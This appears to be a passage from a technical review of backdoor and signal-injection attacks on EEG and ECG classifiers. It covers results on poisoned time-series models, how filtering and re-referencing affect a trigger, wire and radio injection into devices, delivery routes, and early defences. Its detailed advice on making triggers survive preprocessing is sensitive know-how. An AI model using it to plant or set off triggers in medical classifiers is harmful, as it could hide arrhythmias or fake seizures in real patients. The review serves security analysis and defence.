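Some monitors reduce false alarms by comparing two signals. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on connected medical devices, includes an alarm that sounds only if the ECG and an optical pulse sensor indicate the same problem. An attacker who controls only the ECG can't set off that alarm on a healthy patient, because the pulse sensor will still show a normal pulse. But they can silence a real alarm by making the ECG look normal, so a safeguard against false alarms can make missed arrhythmias easier to cause. The benchmark measures both false and missed alarms by comparing the alarm's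 output on clean and altered versions of the same signal, a method that would also suit backdoor tests.

Chang and colleagues suggest several possible motives for causing either error. A patient might want to hide a stigmatized condition, or appear sicker to move up a waiting list for surgery. A dishonest clinic could bill for unnecessary treatment, and an insurer might profit from changing the results in either direction. As evidence that such motives exist, they cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people over healthcare fraud with $1.6 billion in actual losses. They don't claim that anyone in that case tampered with a model, and conventional fraud doesn't require a backdoor.

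### Heartbeats in general time-series attacks

Other studies have tested backdoors on many kinds of time series, often including ECGs. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used 13 datasets that ranged from earthquakes to spoken digits. (This isn't the Jiang who led the work on poisoned EEG datasets.) Two of the datasets contain heartbeats, the single-channel ECG5000 and a smaller two-channel set.

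Their attack trains a second network, called a generator, to make a different trigger for every signal. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to make changes that push a signal towards the target class, and the classifier, which learns to associate those changes with that class. No change may exceed 10% of the signal's range. The researchers compared this attack with simpler triggers, including one that imitates the hum that mains electricity adds to ECGs.

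These are the attack success rates at 10% poisoning, averaged here over three networks:

| Trigger | ECG5000 | Two-channel ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start | 56% | 60% |
| Mains hum | 76% | 79% |
| Generator, attacker only poisons the data | 86% | 82% |
| Generator, attacker trains the classifier | nearly 100% | 100% |

On the two-channel data, the mains hum worked almost as well as the generator when the attacker could only poison the data. A hum is far simpler to produce than a different trigger for each heartbeat, but it could also set off the backdoor by accident, since real ECGs often contain mains hum.

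The ECG5000 figures may be inflated. Jiang, Ma and colleagues chose the first class in each dataset as the target, and in ECG5000 that class is normal beats, which make up about 58% of the data. If they included normal beats in the attack success rate, a classifier that ignored the trigger would still score close to 58%. The fixed pattern's 56% would then mean it had no effect.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, attacked finished models without access to their training data, as Wang and colleagues had done. They started with an unrelated dataset and altered its samples until the victim model sorted them into every one of its classes. Then they continued training the model on these samples, with and without a trigger, while keeping its answers to the samples without the trigger close to what they had been. This worked well on some heartbeat classifiers. The results for a fixed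 trigger were:

| Network | ECG200: clean accuracy | ECG200: attack success rate | ECG5000: clean accuracy | ECG5000: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 87.0% → 83.0% | 54.7% | 94.2% → 93.9% | 100% |
| LSTMFCN | 87.0% → 78.0% | 76.6% | 94.2% → 94.5% | 72.1% |
| MACNN | 86.0% → 86.0% | 54.7% | 93.9% → 88.1% | 92.9% |
| TCN | 89.0% → 87.0% | 100% | 93.3% → 81.6% | 91.5% |

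Across five triggers, four networks and the two heartbeat datasets, the attack success rate reached 100% nine times, but only the two cases in the table above also had good clean accuracy. In the other seven, clean accuracy fell to 58.4% on ECG5000 or to 36% or 37% on ECG200. A classifier that gives every beat the target label would score almost exactly the same, so in these cases the attack had broken the model instead of planting a backdoor in it.

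The mains hum was also much less reliable as a trigger here than in Jiang, Ma and colleagues' experiments. On ECG5000, Dong and colleagues' attack on LSTMFCN had success rates of only 4% to 13% with the hum. Training a finished model to respond to such a trigger may be harder than including the trigger in its original training.

These results are weak evidence about patients in general. ECG5000 consists of single heartbeats, already cut out and aligned, from one long recording of one person with heart failure. Testing a backdoor on it therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor would work on another patient, with a different monitor, or when the trigger starts in the middle of a beat.

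More recent attacks may not have been tested on ECG data. *BadTime* describes FreqBack, which finds the frequencies a model is most sensitive to and builds the trigger from them, much as Professor X does for EEG. *TimeGuard* (2026) notes that earlier backdoors for time-series classifiers mainly targeted physiological and activity signals, but it is about forecasting.

### Twelve leads and pretrained ECG models

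A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, calculated from ten electrodes. The experiments above used one or two channels. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of a backdoor in a 12-lead classifier or an ECG foundation model, though it could easily have missed one.

Extra leads would give an attacker more places to put a trigger, but would also make some triggers easier to find. The limb leads are mathematically related; lead III, for example, equals lead II minus lead I. If an attacker edits a stored file and adds a cosine wave to lead I alone, the three leads no longer fit this equation, and simple software could detect the mismatch. A careful attacker would change the related leads to match. A voltage added at an electrode would preserve the relationship, but would appear in several leads at once.

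Developers already reuse pretrained 12-lead models in the way Wang and colleagues' attack requires. *CADENCE* (2026), for instance, keeps a pretrained model frozen and analyses its internal features using 150,000 ECGs. A backdoor in the frozen layers would remain, although *CADENCE* studies how the model represents the heart and doesn't use it to treat patients.

It is less clear whether a backdoor in a 12-lead model would still work after a developer moved the model to a single-lead handheld monitor. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares eight pretrained models on a public 12-lead dataset and reports much lower scores when they receive only lead I or lead II. If the models depend that heavily on the full set of leads, a trigger spread across several leads might fail too. An attacker targeting handheld monitors could put the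 trigger in lead I, which these monitors usually record.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tried to add their triggers to a living person's ECG. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) used hardware to inject false signals into ECG sensor readings, but their "adversarial beats" are an evasion attack rather than a backdoor.

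## What amplifiers, referencing and filters do to a trigger

A trigger that enters at the skin passes through an amplifier, a digitiser and several software steps before it reaches the classifier. Early evasion attacks on BCIs skipped most of these stages. According to Meng and colleagues, they all needed a module that altered the EEG between preprocessing and classification, which is hard to insert into a real BCI because the same software may do both. A trigger pulse can enter earlier, but then the preprocessing acts on it too.

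A trigger can still work after amplifiers, referencing and filters alter it. If the poisoned training data went through the same steps, the model has learned the altered trigger and will receive the same one in use. The trigger must stay strong enough to stand out from the patient's own signal, and the live version must closely resemble the one in the training data.

### The amplifier

An EEG amplifier responds to the difference between each electrode and a reference, so it cancels almost all of any voltage that reaches both equally, called a common-mode signal. The common-mode rejection ratio measures how well it does this. At a ratio of 100,000 (100 decibels), a common-mode voltage of 1 millivolt has the same effect on the output as a difference of 0.01 microvolts.

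The contact between electrode and skin usually limits this cancellation more than the amplifier does. A tiny current flows through each contact into the amplifier, and a poor contact loses slightly more voltage than a good one. If one contact has 10,000 ohms more resistance than the reference contact, and the amplifier's input resistance is 100 million ohms, about one part in 10,000 of the common-mode voltage becomes a difference between the two inputs. To produce a 4-microvolt pulse in that channel, an attacker would need a common-mode pulse of 40 millivolts.

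The height of such a pulse would also vary across channels with the quality of each contact, and would change as the gel dried or the cap moved. An attacker does better with a voltage that already differs between the electrode and the reference, because the amplifier magnifies that difference just as it does the EEG.

ECG machines usually have a further protection called the driven right leg. A circuit measures the voltage that the electrodes share (the common-mode voltage), inverts it, amplifies it and feeds it back into the body through an electrode on the right leg. With a feedback gain of 99, a hundredth of the common-mode voltage remains. The circuit doesn't reduce voltage differences between electrodes, so it wouldn't stop a trigger that reached one arm more strongly than the other.

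Meng and colleagues' pulses never passed through an amplifier, so their results apply only to the later stages.

### Sampling and filtering

A digitiser can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. A higher frequency shows up as a false lower one. At 128 samples a second, for example, a 120 Hz wave looks like an 8 Hz one. An anti-alias filter prevents this by removing the high frequencies before sampling, and software should do the same before it reduces the sampling rate.

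In the 2023 article, Meng and colleagues started with P300 data at 2,048 samples a second and motor imagery data at 250, and reduced both to 128. Data at that rate can't represent frequencies above 64 Hz. In the P300 data, a 20-millisecond pulse shrinks from 41 samples to two or three, and its corners become rounder. The loss is small, since only about a tenth of the pulse train's power lies above 64 Hz.

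The rest of the power is at multiples of 5 Hz. The table gives each component's share of the total, leaving out the constant offset, for the standard pulse with a period of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle of 10%:

| Frequency (Hz) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of power | 21.5% | 19.4% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 9.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

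Many systems have a notch filter that removes mains hum. A 50 Hz notch leaves this pulse unchanged, because the pulse has no component at that frequency. A 60 Hz notch, as used in North America, removes about 0.5% of the pulse's power. The same filters would almost completely remove the imitation mains hum that Jiang, Ma and colleagues used as a trigger for heartbeat classifiers, if the trigger entered the signal before the filter.

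The band-pass filter matters more. The 1 to 40 Hz filter in the P300 and error-related experiments keeps eight of the pulse's components and 89% of its power. The article's 4 to 40 Hz filter for motor imagery keeps the same eight. The preprint's 8 to 30 Hz filter keeps five components, from 10 to 30 Hz, and 63% of the power. Real filters cut off gradually, so they would weaken the components at 30 and 40 Hz somewhat, but these are among the weakest.

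An ideal 8 to 30 Hz filter turns the rectangular pulse into a rounded bump about 0.74 times as high as the original, with a dip about half that size on each side. A convolutional network can learn this shape as easily as a rectangle. Meng and colleagues plotted poisoned trials before and after resampling and band-pass filtering, and concluded that these steps can't eliminate the trigger.

How well a pulse survives depends largely on its width. Nearly 90% of a pulse train's power lies below the frequency where its spectrum first falls to zero, which equals one divided by the pulse width. That frequency is 50 Hz for a 20-millisecond pulse but only 5 Hz for the 200-millisecond pulse in the transfer-learning experiments. A narrow pulse also spreads its power over many frequencies without the attacker planning it. Liu and colleagues had to build a reward for widely spaced frequencies into Professor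 X to get a similar spread.

### How small is half a per cent?

In the P300 tests, the pulse heights were 0.5% to 1.5% of the raw signal's standard deviation. Slow drifts, which the filter later removed, may have inflated that standard deviation.

A rough calculation suggests that they must have. Suppose that the filtered EEG has a standard deviation $s$ and behaves like random noise, spread evenly from 1 to 40 Hz and independent in each of the 32 channels. A one-second trial then contains about 78 independent values per channel (twice the bandwidth of 39 Hz). The filtered pulse has an average power of $0.080a^2$. For a detector that knew the pulse's exact shape and timing, a pulse of height $a$ would shift the output by

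$$\frac{a}{s}\sqrt{0.080 \times 78 \times 32} \approx 14\,\frac{a}{s}$$

standard deviations. If $a$ really were 1% of $s$, the shift would be 0.14, too small to have much effect on any classifier.

Yet in the preprint, the 1% pulse had an attack success rate of 97.57% against EEGNet. If EEGNet would have classified about a third of the non-target trials as targets even without the pulse, raising that share to 97.57% takes a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations. The pulse would then need to be about 17% of the filtered EEG's standard deviation. By the same reasoning, the 0.5% pulse would be 8 or 9% of it.

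These figures are inferred from a simplified model of EEG, not measured. Real EEG is weaker at high frequencies, which makes the pulse easier to detect, but neighbouring channels tend to rise and fall together, which makes a pulse that is identical in all of them harder to detect. A trained network also does worse than an ideal detector. The true percentages could easily be double or half these, but it's very unlikely that the pulse was only 0.5% or 1% of what the classifier received.

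The pulse may still have been tiny in absolute terms. If the filtered EEG had a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the 0.5% pulse would have been just under 1 microvolt high, and a person looking at the trace would miss it.

### Subtracting the average

Average re-referencing, which subtracts the mean of all the channels, is a bigger threat to the pulse than filtering. Suppose that the attacker adds a pulse of height $a$ to $k$ of $C$ channels. The mean rises by $ak/C$, so the pulse becomes

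$$a\left(1 - \frac{k}{C}\right) \text{ in the } k \text{ channels, and } -\frac{ak}{C} \text{ in the others.}$$

If the pulse is the same in every channel, then $k = C$ and it vanishes. A pulse on 3 of the 32 P300 channels keeps a height of $0.906a$ there and leaves an inverted copy of height $0.094a$ in the other 29. The pulse's total power across all channels falls by the fraction $k/C$, so a trigger on 10% of the channels loses only 10% of its power.

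The software can filter the EEG before or after re-referencing it to the average and get the same result, because filtering combines values of one channel at different times, while re-referencing combines different channels at the same time.

An attacker who knows the reference electrode can also add the pulse only there. Subtracting the reference then puts an inverted pulse in every other channel. But if the software later subtracts the average of those channels, the pulse disappears, because it is the same in all of them. Since attackers often won't know which referencing method a BCI uses, Meng and colleagues recommend adding the pulse to a subset of channels.

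In the article, they tried this on randomly chosen sets of 10%, 20% and 30% of the channels, and report attack success rates comparable with, or even higher than, those for all channels. The figures in Meng and colleagues' preprint are much less uniform. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

| Channels with the pulse | DeepCNN, P300 | Common spatial patterns with logistic regression, motor imagery |
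|---|---|---|
| All | 98.65% | 25.75% |
| 30% | 90.83% | 55.06% |
| 20% | 72.57% | 63.40% |
| 10% | 57.31% | 27.46% |

The attack success rate on DeepCNN fell by more than 40 percentage points when the pulse was on only a tenth of the channels. The attack worked better on EEGNet, with a success rate of 86.91% on the same data. The drop makes sense because a pulse on 3 channels has less than a tenth of the total power of a pulse on 32. If an attacker uses fewer channels so that the trigger survives average re-referencing, the success rate therefore falls mainly because of the smaller number of channels, and much less because of the subtraction itself.

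The result was different for common spatial patterns, which had seemed to resist the attack. The attack's success rate more than doubled when the pulse was on 20% or 30% of the channels, then fell back at 10%. Meng and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that EEG channels tend to rise and fall together, so a pulse that is the same in all of them resembles the strongest background activity. A pulse on only a few channels makes them differ from their neighbours in an unusual way, which a weighted sum of channels can detect.

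A simple example roughly reproduces the experiment's pattern. It assumes that the preprint's 15 motor imagery channels have equal variance and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. In the best possible weighted sum of the channels, the ratio of pulse power to background power is the same for a pulse on one channel as for a pulse on all 15, and 2.6 times as high for a pulse on three. The example's peak falls at more channels than the experiment's. Still, at least part of the method's apparent resistance seems to come from the attacker's choice to put the same pulse on every channel.

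The channels in these tests were also scattered at random over the head, whereas an outside source would probably affect a group of neighbouring electrodes, each to a different degree. Average re-referencing removes only the part of the pulse that all channels share, so the differences between channels would remain. If the pulse's height varied across channels with a standard deviation of $0.2a$, for example, pulses of about that size would be left.

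### More elaborate cleaning

Meng and colleagues also tested the attack on EEGNet with three preprocessing methods: common average referencing, the surface Laplacian and artifact subspace reconstruction. All three clearly improved clean accuracy on motor imagery but hardly changed it on the other two datasets. In most cases, they had little effect on the attack, but artifact subspace reconstruction lowered the attack success rate on the error-related data, and all three methods lowered it on P300 when the trigger was a chirp.

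Common average referencing should erase a pulse shared by every channel. To get this result, the researchers must have put the triggers on only some of the channels, given them different heights, or added them after the subtraction, but they don't specify which. If they added the triggers afterwards, the test would not show whether a trigger can survive referencing.

The surface Laplacian compares each electrode with its neighbours instead of with the whole head. In a simple version, the software subtracts the average of the nearest electrodes. A pulse on one isolated electrode keeps its full height. On a square grid where each electrode has four neighbours, a pulse that covers a three-by-three block disappears at the centre and falls to a quarter of its height in the middle of each side and half at the corners. The Laplacian is therefore likely to weaken a trigger from a source that affects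 a whole patch of scalp more than it weakened the scattered pulses in the tests.

*Independent Low-Rank Matrix Analysis-Based Automatic Artifact Reduction Technique* explains that signals from the eyes and muscles are unavoidable in everyday settings because people can't easily control these movements, and that strong contamination can readily make a BCI less accurate. Developers therefore design artifact removal methods to find disturbances like blinks, which are often several times larger than the EEG.

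Artifact subspace reconstruction estimates the normal range of variation from a clean stretch of the recording. It then splits each new stretch into components, discards any whose variation far exceeds that range, and rebuilds the channels from the rest. A pulse of a few microvolts would rarely push a component that far. This may be why the method usually had little effect on the attack, although it doesn't explain the lower success rate on the error-related data. A stronger trigger would be more likely to be removed, so the attacker has a reason to keep it small.

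Methods that separate a recording into independent sources could be a bigger problem for the attacker. A trigger that adds the same waveform to several channels in fixed proportions is the kind of source these methods are built to isolate. The software would still have to classify it as an artifact before removing it, and a program designed to detect blinks and muscle activity might keep it.

The last step before classification is usually normalisation. Meng and colleagues subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. This scales the trigger and the EEG by the same factor, so the trigger is as easy to detect as before. A large movement artifact can still weaken the trigger by raising the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else in the trial.

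On the P300 data, the researchers also clipped values to between −10 and 10 (they don't give the unit) before normalising. A pulse that lands where the signal has already reached the upper limit disappears completely. In the live version of the attack, the phases are random, so different pulses would be lost in different trials, and a five-pulse trigger would usually keep some of them.

### What changes for ECG

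Hospital ECG machines usually keep a wider range of frequencies than BCIs, typically 0.05 to 150 Hz for diagnosis. That range would contain about 96% of the standard pulse train's power. Bedside monitors often keep only about 0.5 to 40 Hz, which has nearly the same effect on the pulse as an EEG filter.

The greater difference between EEG and ECG is in the signal itself. A 4-microvolt pulse would be lost beside a 1,000-microvolt heartbeat, so an ECG trigger generally has to be larger. But the ECG trace is almost flat between beats, so a trigger stands out more there than in the constant activity of an EEG. If Chang and colleagues' cosine wave was 25 microvolts high, it would measure a quarter of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, which a cardiologist could easily overlook, though a classifier could still learn it.

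ECG leads also limit which triggers an attacker can produce at the skin. Each limb lead is the difference between two limb electrodes, and each chest lead is the difference between a chest electrode and the average of both arms and the left leg. A voltage $a$ at a single electrode therefore appears in a fixed pattern:

| Electrode with the added voltage | Lead I | Lead II | Lead III | Chest leads |
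|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm | $-a$ | $-a$ | 0 | $-a/3$ in each |
| Left arm | $a$ | 0 | $-a$ | $-a/3$ in each |
| Left leg | 0 | $a$ | $a$ | $-a/3$ in each |
| One chest electrode | 0 | 0 | 0 | $a$ in its own lead, 0 in the others |

No combination of voltages at the electrodes would put a trigger in lead I alone. An attacker who plans to use the trigger on a live patient would therefore have to poison the training data with one of the patterns in the table. A trigger at a chest electrode is simplest because it stays in one lead. A handheld single-lead monitor avoids these complications because it measures only the difference between two points, usually the hands.

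How the software divides the recording also affects the trigger. Many ECG classifiers receive single heartbeats, which the software extracts by finding the tall spike and cutting a window around it. The heartbeat therefore sets when the window starts, and an outside pulse train is not synchronized with it. A repeating pulse addresses this, as it does unknown EEG trial times, because a 0.6-second window contains three 0.2-second periods wherever it starts, so random phases in the training data should cover the possible positions.

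Some software also stretches or squeezes every beat to the same number of samples. At 60 beats a minute, a beat lasts one second and contains five trigger pulses, but at 100 beats a minute it lasts 0.6 seconds and contains three. After resizing, the trigger's pulse spacing and width therefore vary with heart rate. EEGNet tolerated similar changes, but Meng and colleagues didn't test heartbeats.

Averaging is a stronger obstacle. Some machines reduce noise by combining the beats of a ten-second recording into one typical beat. Averaging ten beats would shrink a trigger that isn't synchronised with the heart to about a third of its height, because it falls at a different point in each beat. A trigger at a fixed point in every beat would keep its full height, and the pattern Wang and colleagues optimised occupies a fixed window of this kind. Producing it on a live patient would require a source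 that follows the heartbeat.

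## Adding a trigger to a live recording

A limited search found no published case of anyone activating an EEG or ECG backdoor through real hardware. Meng and colleagues describe their pulse as "very easy to implement", and Jiang and colleagues call it practically feasible, but neither group reports a test with an electrode, a cable or an antenna.

The closest physical evidence comes from experiments that put false signals into heart and brain recorders whose software contained no backdoor.

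### False heartbeats through a wire

Ono and colleagues designed two short waveforms, which they called adversarial beats, to make a classifier mistake normal heartbeats for premature ones. The first was meant to get them labeled as premature beats from the upper part of the heart, and the second as premature beats from the lower chambers. Each waveform had to work on any heartbeat and at any position within it. It also had to stay within the frequencies that the software keeps and be too small for the software to count as an extra heartbeat.

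When the researchers added the waveforms to stored ECGs by computer, the first succeeded 65.4% of the time and the second 56.2%. They then tried both on a volunteer with a healthy heart. The attacking device read five seconds of the volunteer's ECG, found the heartbeats, and added copies of the waveform in the same rhythm, making 40 injections in each two-minute recording. Averaged over ten recordings, the classifier reported about five extra premature beats with the first waveform (12.5% of injections) and three with the second (7.5%).

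Both waveforms' success rates therefore fell by more than four fifths between the computer tests and the test on the volunteer. Ono and colleagues suspect noise in the hardware and errors in fitting the waveform to the heartbeat. Their device set the waveform's length from the average spacing of the beats over five seconds, so the length was wrong for a beat that came early or late. A waveform that landed on a peak also changed the height of the whole beat, which may have lowered the success rate because the classifier receives every beat rescaled to the same range.

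The remaining effect is small compared with the classifier's usual error rate. Without any injection, the classifier mislabelled about 7.8% of the volunteer's beats, or roughly 12 in a recording of 150. Isolated premature beats are also common in healthy people, so three to five more in two minutes would seldom change anyone's treatment.

Even this result came from a test that favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the classifier's parameters, and they added the waveform after the ECG module had amplified and filtered the volunteer's signal, so it didn't have to pass through an electrode or survive an amplifier's common-mode rejection. The waveforms were also large, at 19% and 40% of the height of a heartbeat, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist looking at the trace could become suspicious. They conclude that the most likely attacker is a hospital employee with access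 to both the device and the details of the model.

### Interference with cardiac devices

In *Ghost Talk* (2013), a decade before most of this work, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could wirelessly put a false heartbeat into a cardiac device. Any conductor near a transmitter picks up a small voltage, and an ECG machine's leads are long conductors attached to a very sensitive amplifier.

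The researchers connected a hospital-style ECG machine to a patient simulator and set the simulator to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood. They transmitted an imitation of a steady heartbeat. After one or two minutes, the false beats appeared on the printout, and the machine reported a heart rate of 66 beats a minute.

This result is worrying, but the test conditions favoured the attack. The researchers left two of the machine's leads disconnected and placed them within 5 centimetres of the antenna. A loose lead picks up far more interference than one attached to skin, and many monitors sound an alarm when a lead comes off.

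The team also tested a pacemaker and three implanted defibrillators, using an amplifier with an output of about 10 watts. A pacemaker stimulates the heart only when it senses no natural beat, so false beats can make it stop pacing. The distance at which this worked depended heavily on what surrounded the device:

| Surroundings | Median greatest distance at which pacing stopped |
|---|---|
| Open air, four devices | 0.68 to 1.57 m |
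| Only the tips of the leads in salt water, two devices | 3 and 5 cm |
| Device and leads fully in salt water | no effect |
| Synthetic human body, one device | 8 cm |

One of the three defibrillators also delivered shocks when the researchers transmitted a recording of real ventricular fibrillation. This worked at up to 1.67 metres in open air but not in salt water.

The body conducts electricity much as salt water does, which gives an implant considerable protection. Electrodes on the skin and their cables lack this protection. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* likewise warns that brain devices worn outside the skull are particularly exposed to attacks from a distance.

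*Ghost Talk* involved no machine learning. Its false signals imitated a heartbeat or an arrhythmia, so they had to be strong enough to dominate the real ones. A backdoor trigger only has to be strong enough for the classifier to detect it, so a much weaker transmission could work.

### False brain waves by radio

Slow signals like heartbeats and brain waves are hard to transmit through the air, which is partly why *Ghost Talk* needed such short distances. Radio waves travel much better but oscillate far too fast for an EEG or ECG device to record. An attacker can instead make the strength of a radio wave rise and fall in the shape of a brain wave. Electronic components are never perfectly linear, and some respond to the wave's changing strength as an AM radio does. The false brain wave then appears inside the device at an ordinary EEG frequency, where filters can't separate it from the real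 signal.

Foo Kune and colleagues couldn't do this with their ECG machine, which filtered out everything they sent at radio frequencies. Two studies published in 2023 found EEG equipment more vulnerable.

In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) put an electrode cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. They used radio from 1.04 metres away to inject sine waves, square waves and noise at brain-wave frequencies into a widely available EEG board.

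The 10 Hz square wave seems to be the closest anyone has come to delivering Meng and colleagues' trigger. Its rectangular pulses repeat every 0.1 seconds, one of the periods they tested, but each pulse fills half the period instead of 5% to 15% of it.

The second half of the experiment took place on a computer. Hossen and colleagues scaled the injected signals to the size of the EEG in a public epilepsy dataset and added them to its recordings, then tested six classifiers that had trained on clean data. These are the accuracies of three of them:

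| Injected signal | Convolutional network | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Sine wave, 10 Hz | 36.8% | 28.8% | 88.0% |
| Square wave, 10 Hz | 25.6% | 24.0% | 81.6% |
| Noise, 4–7 Hz | 20.0% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Sine wave, 50 Hz | 99.2% | 40.0% | 92.8% |

Most of the errors were false alarms. With the square wave, the network's scores imply that it labelled 93 of the 100 normal recordings as seizures and missed none of the 25 real ones. With the noise, it labelled every recording a seizure. Hossen and colleagues left open whether an attacker could hide a seizure instead.

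The experiment shows that a chosen waveform can reach the digitised EEG, and that such a waveform fools a classifier if it is as large as the EEG. Because of the scaling, it doesn't show that the radio signal would have had the right strength on a person's head. The injected waves were also distorted, and a 10 Hz sine wave arrived with other frequencies added.

Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used the same principle against working BCIs. They injected false brain waves by radio into three EEG devices: a research system, an open-source board and a consumer headband. They report that they could make a speller type any character they chose, crash an EEG-controlled drone, and make a meditation app falsely report a calm state. They call this the first remote attack on an EEG device at the physical level, although Hossen and colleagues' workshop paper had appeared four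 months earlier.

*Brain-Hack* is the strongest evidence that a live attack on a BCI is possible. An attacker can't make the speller type a chosen letter with noise alone, because the false signal has to contain the feature the speller looks for. The attack on the headband is listed in Vulners, a database of security flaws, with a medium rating of 6.5 out of 10. According to the entry, the attacker has to be nearby but needs no password and no action by the user, and the app doesn't warn the user about the strong radio signal.

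Such attacks seem to be uncommon outside laboratories. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) says that attacks using electromagnetic interference to control machinery are still rare because they are complicated to carry out.

### Four routes for a trigger

A trigger could enter through the electrodes and cables, through the air, through the device's software or wireless link, or through stored files.

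| Route | Access needed | Control over the waveform | Control over the channels | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with electrodes or leads | touching the equipment | good | good for EEG, limited for ECG | added hardware, a visible change in the trace |
| Radiated interference | being within centimetres to metres | moderate, with distortion | poor | a radio detector, the same pattern in an unused channel |
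| Wireless link or firmware | a way into the connection, the updates or the supply chain | exact | exact | signed firmware, authenticated data, a second recorder |
| Files altered after recording | write access to storage | exact | exact | checksums, comparison with the original |

**Contact.** Patients and hospital staff already have the access this route requires. Ono and colleagues also list manufacturers as possible attackers, since they could build the extra circuit into the product, and note that an insurer or pharmacy would need an accomplice. A wire gives the attacker good control over the waveform, but in an ECG a voltage applied at one electrode appears in several leads in a fixed pattern. The attacker also has to leave something attached to the equipment, where a nurse or technician may find it.

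**Radiated interference** is the only route that works without touching the equipment or breaking into its software, but it gives the attacker the least control. A radio signal reaches many electrodes at once, and its strength in each channel depends on how the cables lie. The transmitter may be out of sight, but the signal is fairly easy to detect. Foo Kune and colleagues propose measuring the interference around a device and distrusting its readings when the level is high. For implants, they also propose checking whether sensed beats are consistent with the refractory period, the short time after a beat when heart tissue can't fire again. There is no equally simple check for EEG, because it has no comparable rule about when activity is impossible.

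An attacker who controls the wireless link or firmware can edit the signal values directly, so even spatial filters can serve as triggers. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports success rates above 90% in most cases for its filter. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* explains that an attacker can replace firmware during manufacture, shipping or a routine update, and that the change can survive a factory reset. It recommends that devices refuse any firmware without a verified digital signature.

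The evidence that brain devices have insecure links is older and less direct. The security company IOActive (2016) remotely crashed three EEG programs, one with a malformed file header and two by opening too many connections. Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) reports that Belgian researchers used inexpensive hardware to take control of a wireless neurostimulator, an implant that sends pulses into the brain. Neither attack added a small pattern to an EEG stream, but both suggest that manufacturers had paid little attention to security.

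**Altering stored files** is technically the easiest way to add a trigger, and it matches what the backdoor experiments did. Chang and colleagues' ECG attack, for example, assumed malware in a hospital's storage. An altered file can change a diagnosis that software makes later, but it can't steer a wheelchair or set off a defibrillator, because those devices act on the signal as it arrives. This method is also the easiest to defend against, since a checksum made at the time of recording would reveal any later change.

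### Would a trigger be easier to deliver than an evasion attack?

A repeating pulse should be easier in several ways to add to a live recording than the waveform from Ono and colleagues' device. The device had to match its waveform to the volunteer's heartbeat, whereas a repeating pulse needs no such matching if the model learned it at random phases.

A trigger can probably also be smaller than an alteration meant to fool an untampered model. Jia and Liao looked for a single alteration that would fool such a model on any ECG recording, and found the usual limit of 10 microvolts too strict. They allowed 100 microvolts in some leads and 200 in others. The alteration then succeeded 82% of the time on the model they had used to design it, but only 58% and 31% on two other kinds of network, and 29% and 35% on two other datasets. Chang and colleagues' cosine wave trigger nearly always worked at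 what was probably 25 microvolts. Both studies were done entirely on computers, but they suggest that training the model to respond to a trigger lets an attacker succeed more often with a smaller signal.

Unlike Hossen and colleagues' attack, a backdoor attack requires poisoning the training data. Transmitting the trigger will not work if the device uses a model trained on data the attacker did not poison.

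An attacker who can inject false brain waves may not need a backdoor. *Brain-Hack* took over a speller without one. A backdoor helps most when the signal the attacker needs is hard to fake. To hide an arrhythmia with a false signal, an attacker would have to cancel the real heartbeat, and Foo Kune and colleagues point out that cancelling a signal requires a very accurate model of it. With a backdoor that makes the model output "normal", the attacker would only have to add a small pattern. Motor imagery is also hard to fake, because the classifier compares activity over different parts of the head, and a radio signal that reaches the whole cap can't easily imitate those differences.

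Small triggers are hard to keep at the right strength. Foo Kune and colleagues' equations imply that, in open space, a waveform recovered from a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Moving from 1 metre to 1.6 metres away, which a person in a wheelchair could do in a second, would make it about two and a half times weaker. A change that large spans the whole range of amplitudes over which Meng and colleagues' P300 pulses worked about equally well. The attacker could transmit more strongly to allow for this, but the trigger would then be easier to see and to detect.

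The effect of distortion is also uncertain. Meng and colleagues tested inexact pulses, but all of them were clean rectangles. Nobody has tested whether a model trained on such a pulse would recognise one that arrived by radio with extra frequencies and a different height in every channel.

No known study has combined the two halves of this attack. The injection experiments show that a chosen waveform can be added to a live recording, and the backdoor experiments show that a poisoned model responds to a waveform in a file. To test both together, researchers would have to inject a trigger while recording from a phantom or a volunteer, then run the recording through a poisoned model. They would also have to run it through a clean model to avoid mistaking the effect of ordinary interference for a working backdoor, because Hossen and colleagues' square wave made an untampered network detect seizures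 almost everywhere.

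## Finding and removing backdoors in EEG and ECG models

A developer can look for a backdoor in the finished model, in the training data, or in the signals the model receives during use. Most methods come from research on images, and *TimeGuard* describes their use on time series as "largely underexplored". An attacker who knows which defence a developer uses can design the backdoor to evade it, so a defence tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it may seem more effective than it is.

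### Fine-tuning and random pruning

The simplest defence is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on clean data. Meng and colleagues used 10% of the test trials for this, about 34 in the error-related data, 58 in motor imagery and 330 in P300. Fine-tuning adds little work, since many BCIs need a calibration session anyway. It raised the accuracy of Meng and colleagues' models on clean data, but often left part of the backdoor in place, as Jiang and colleagues also found.

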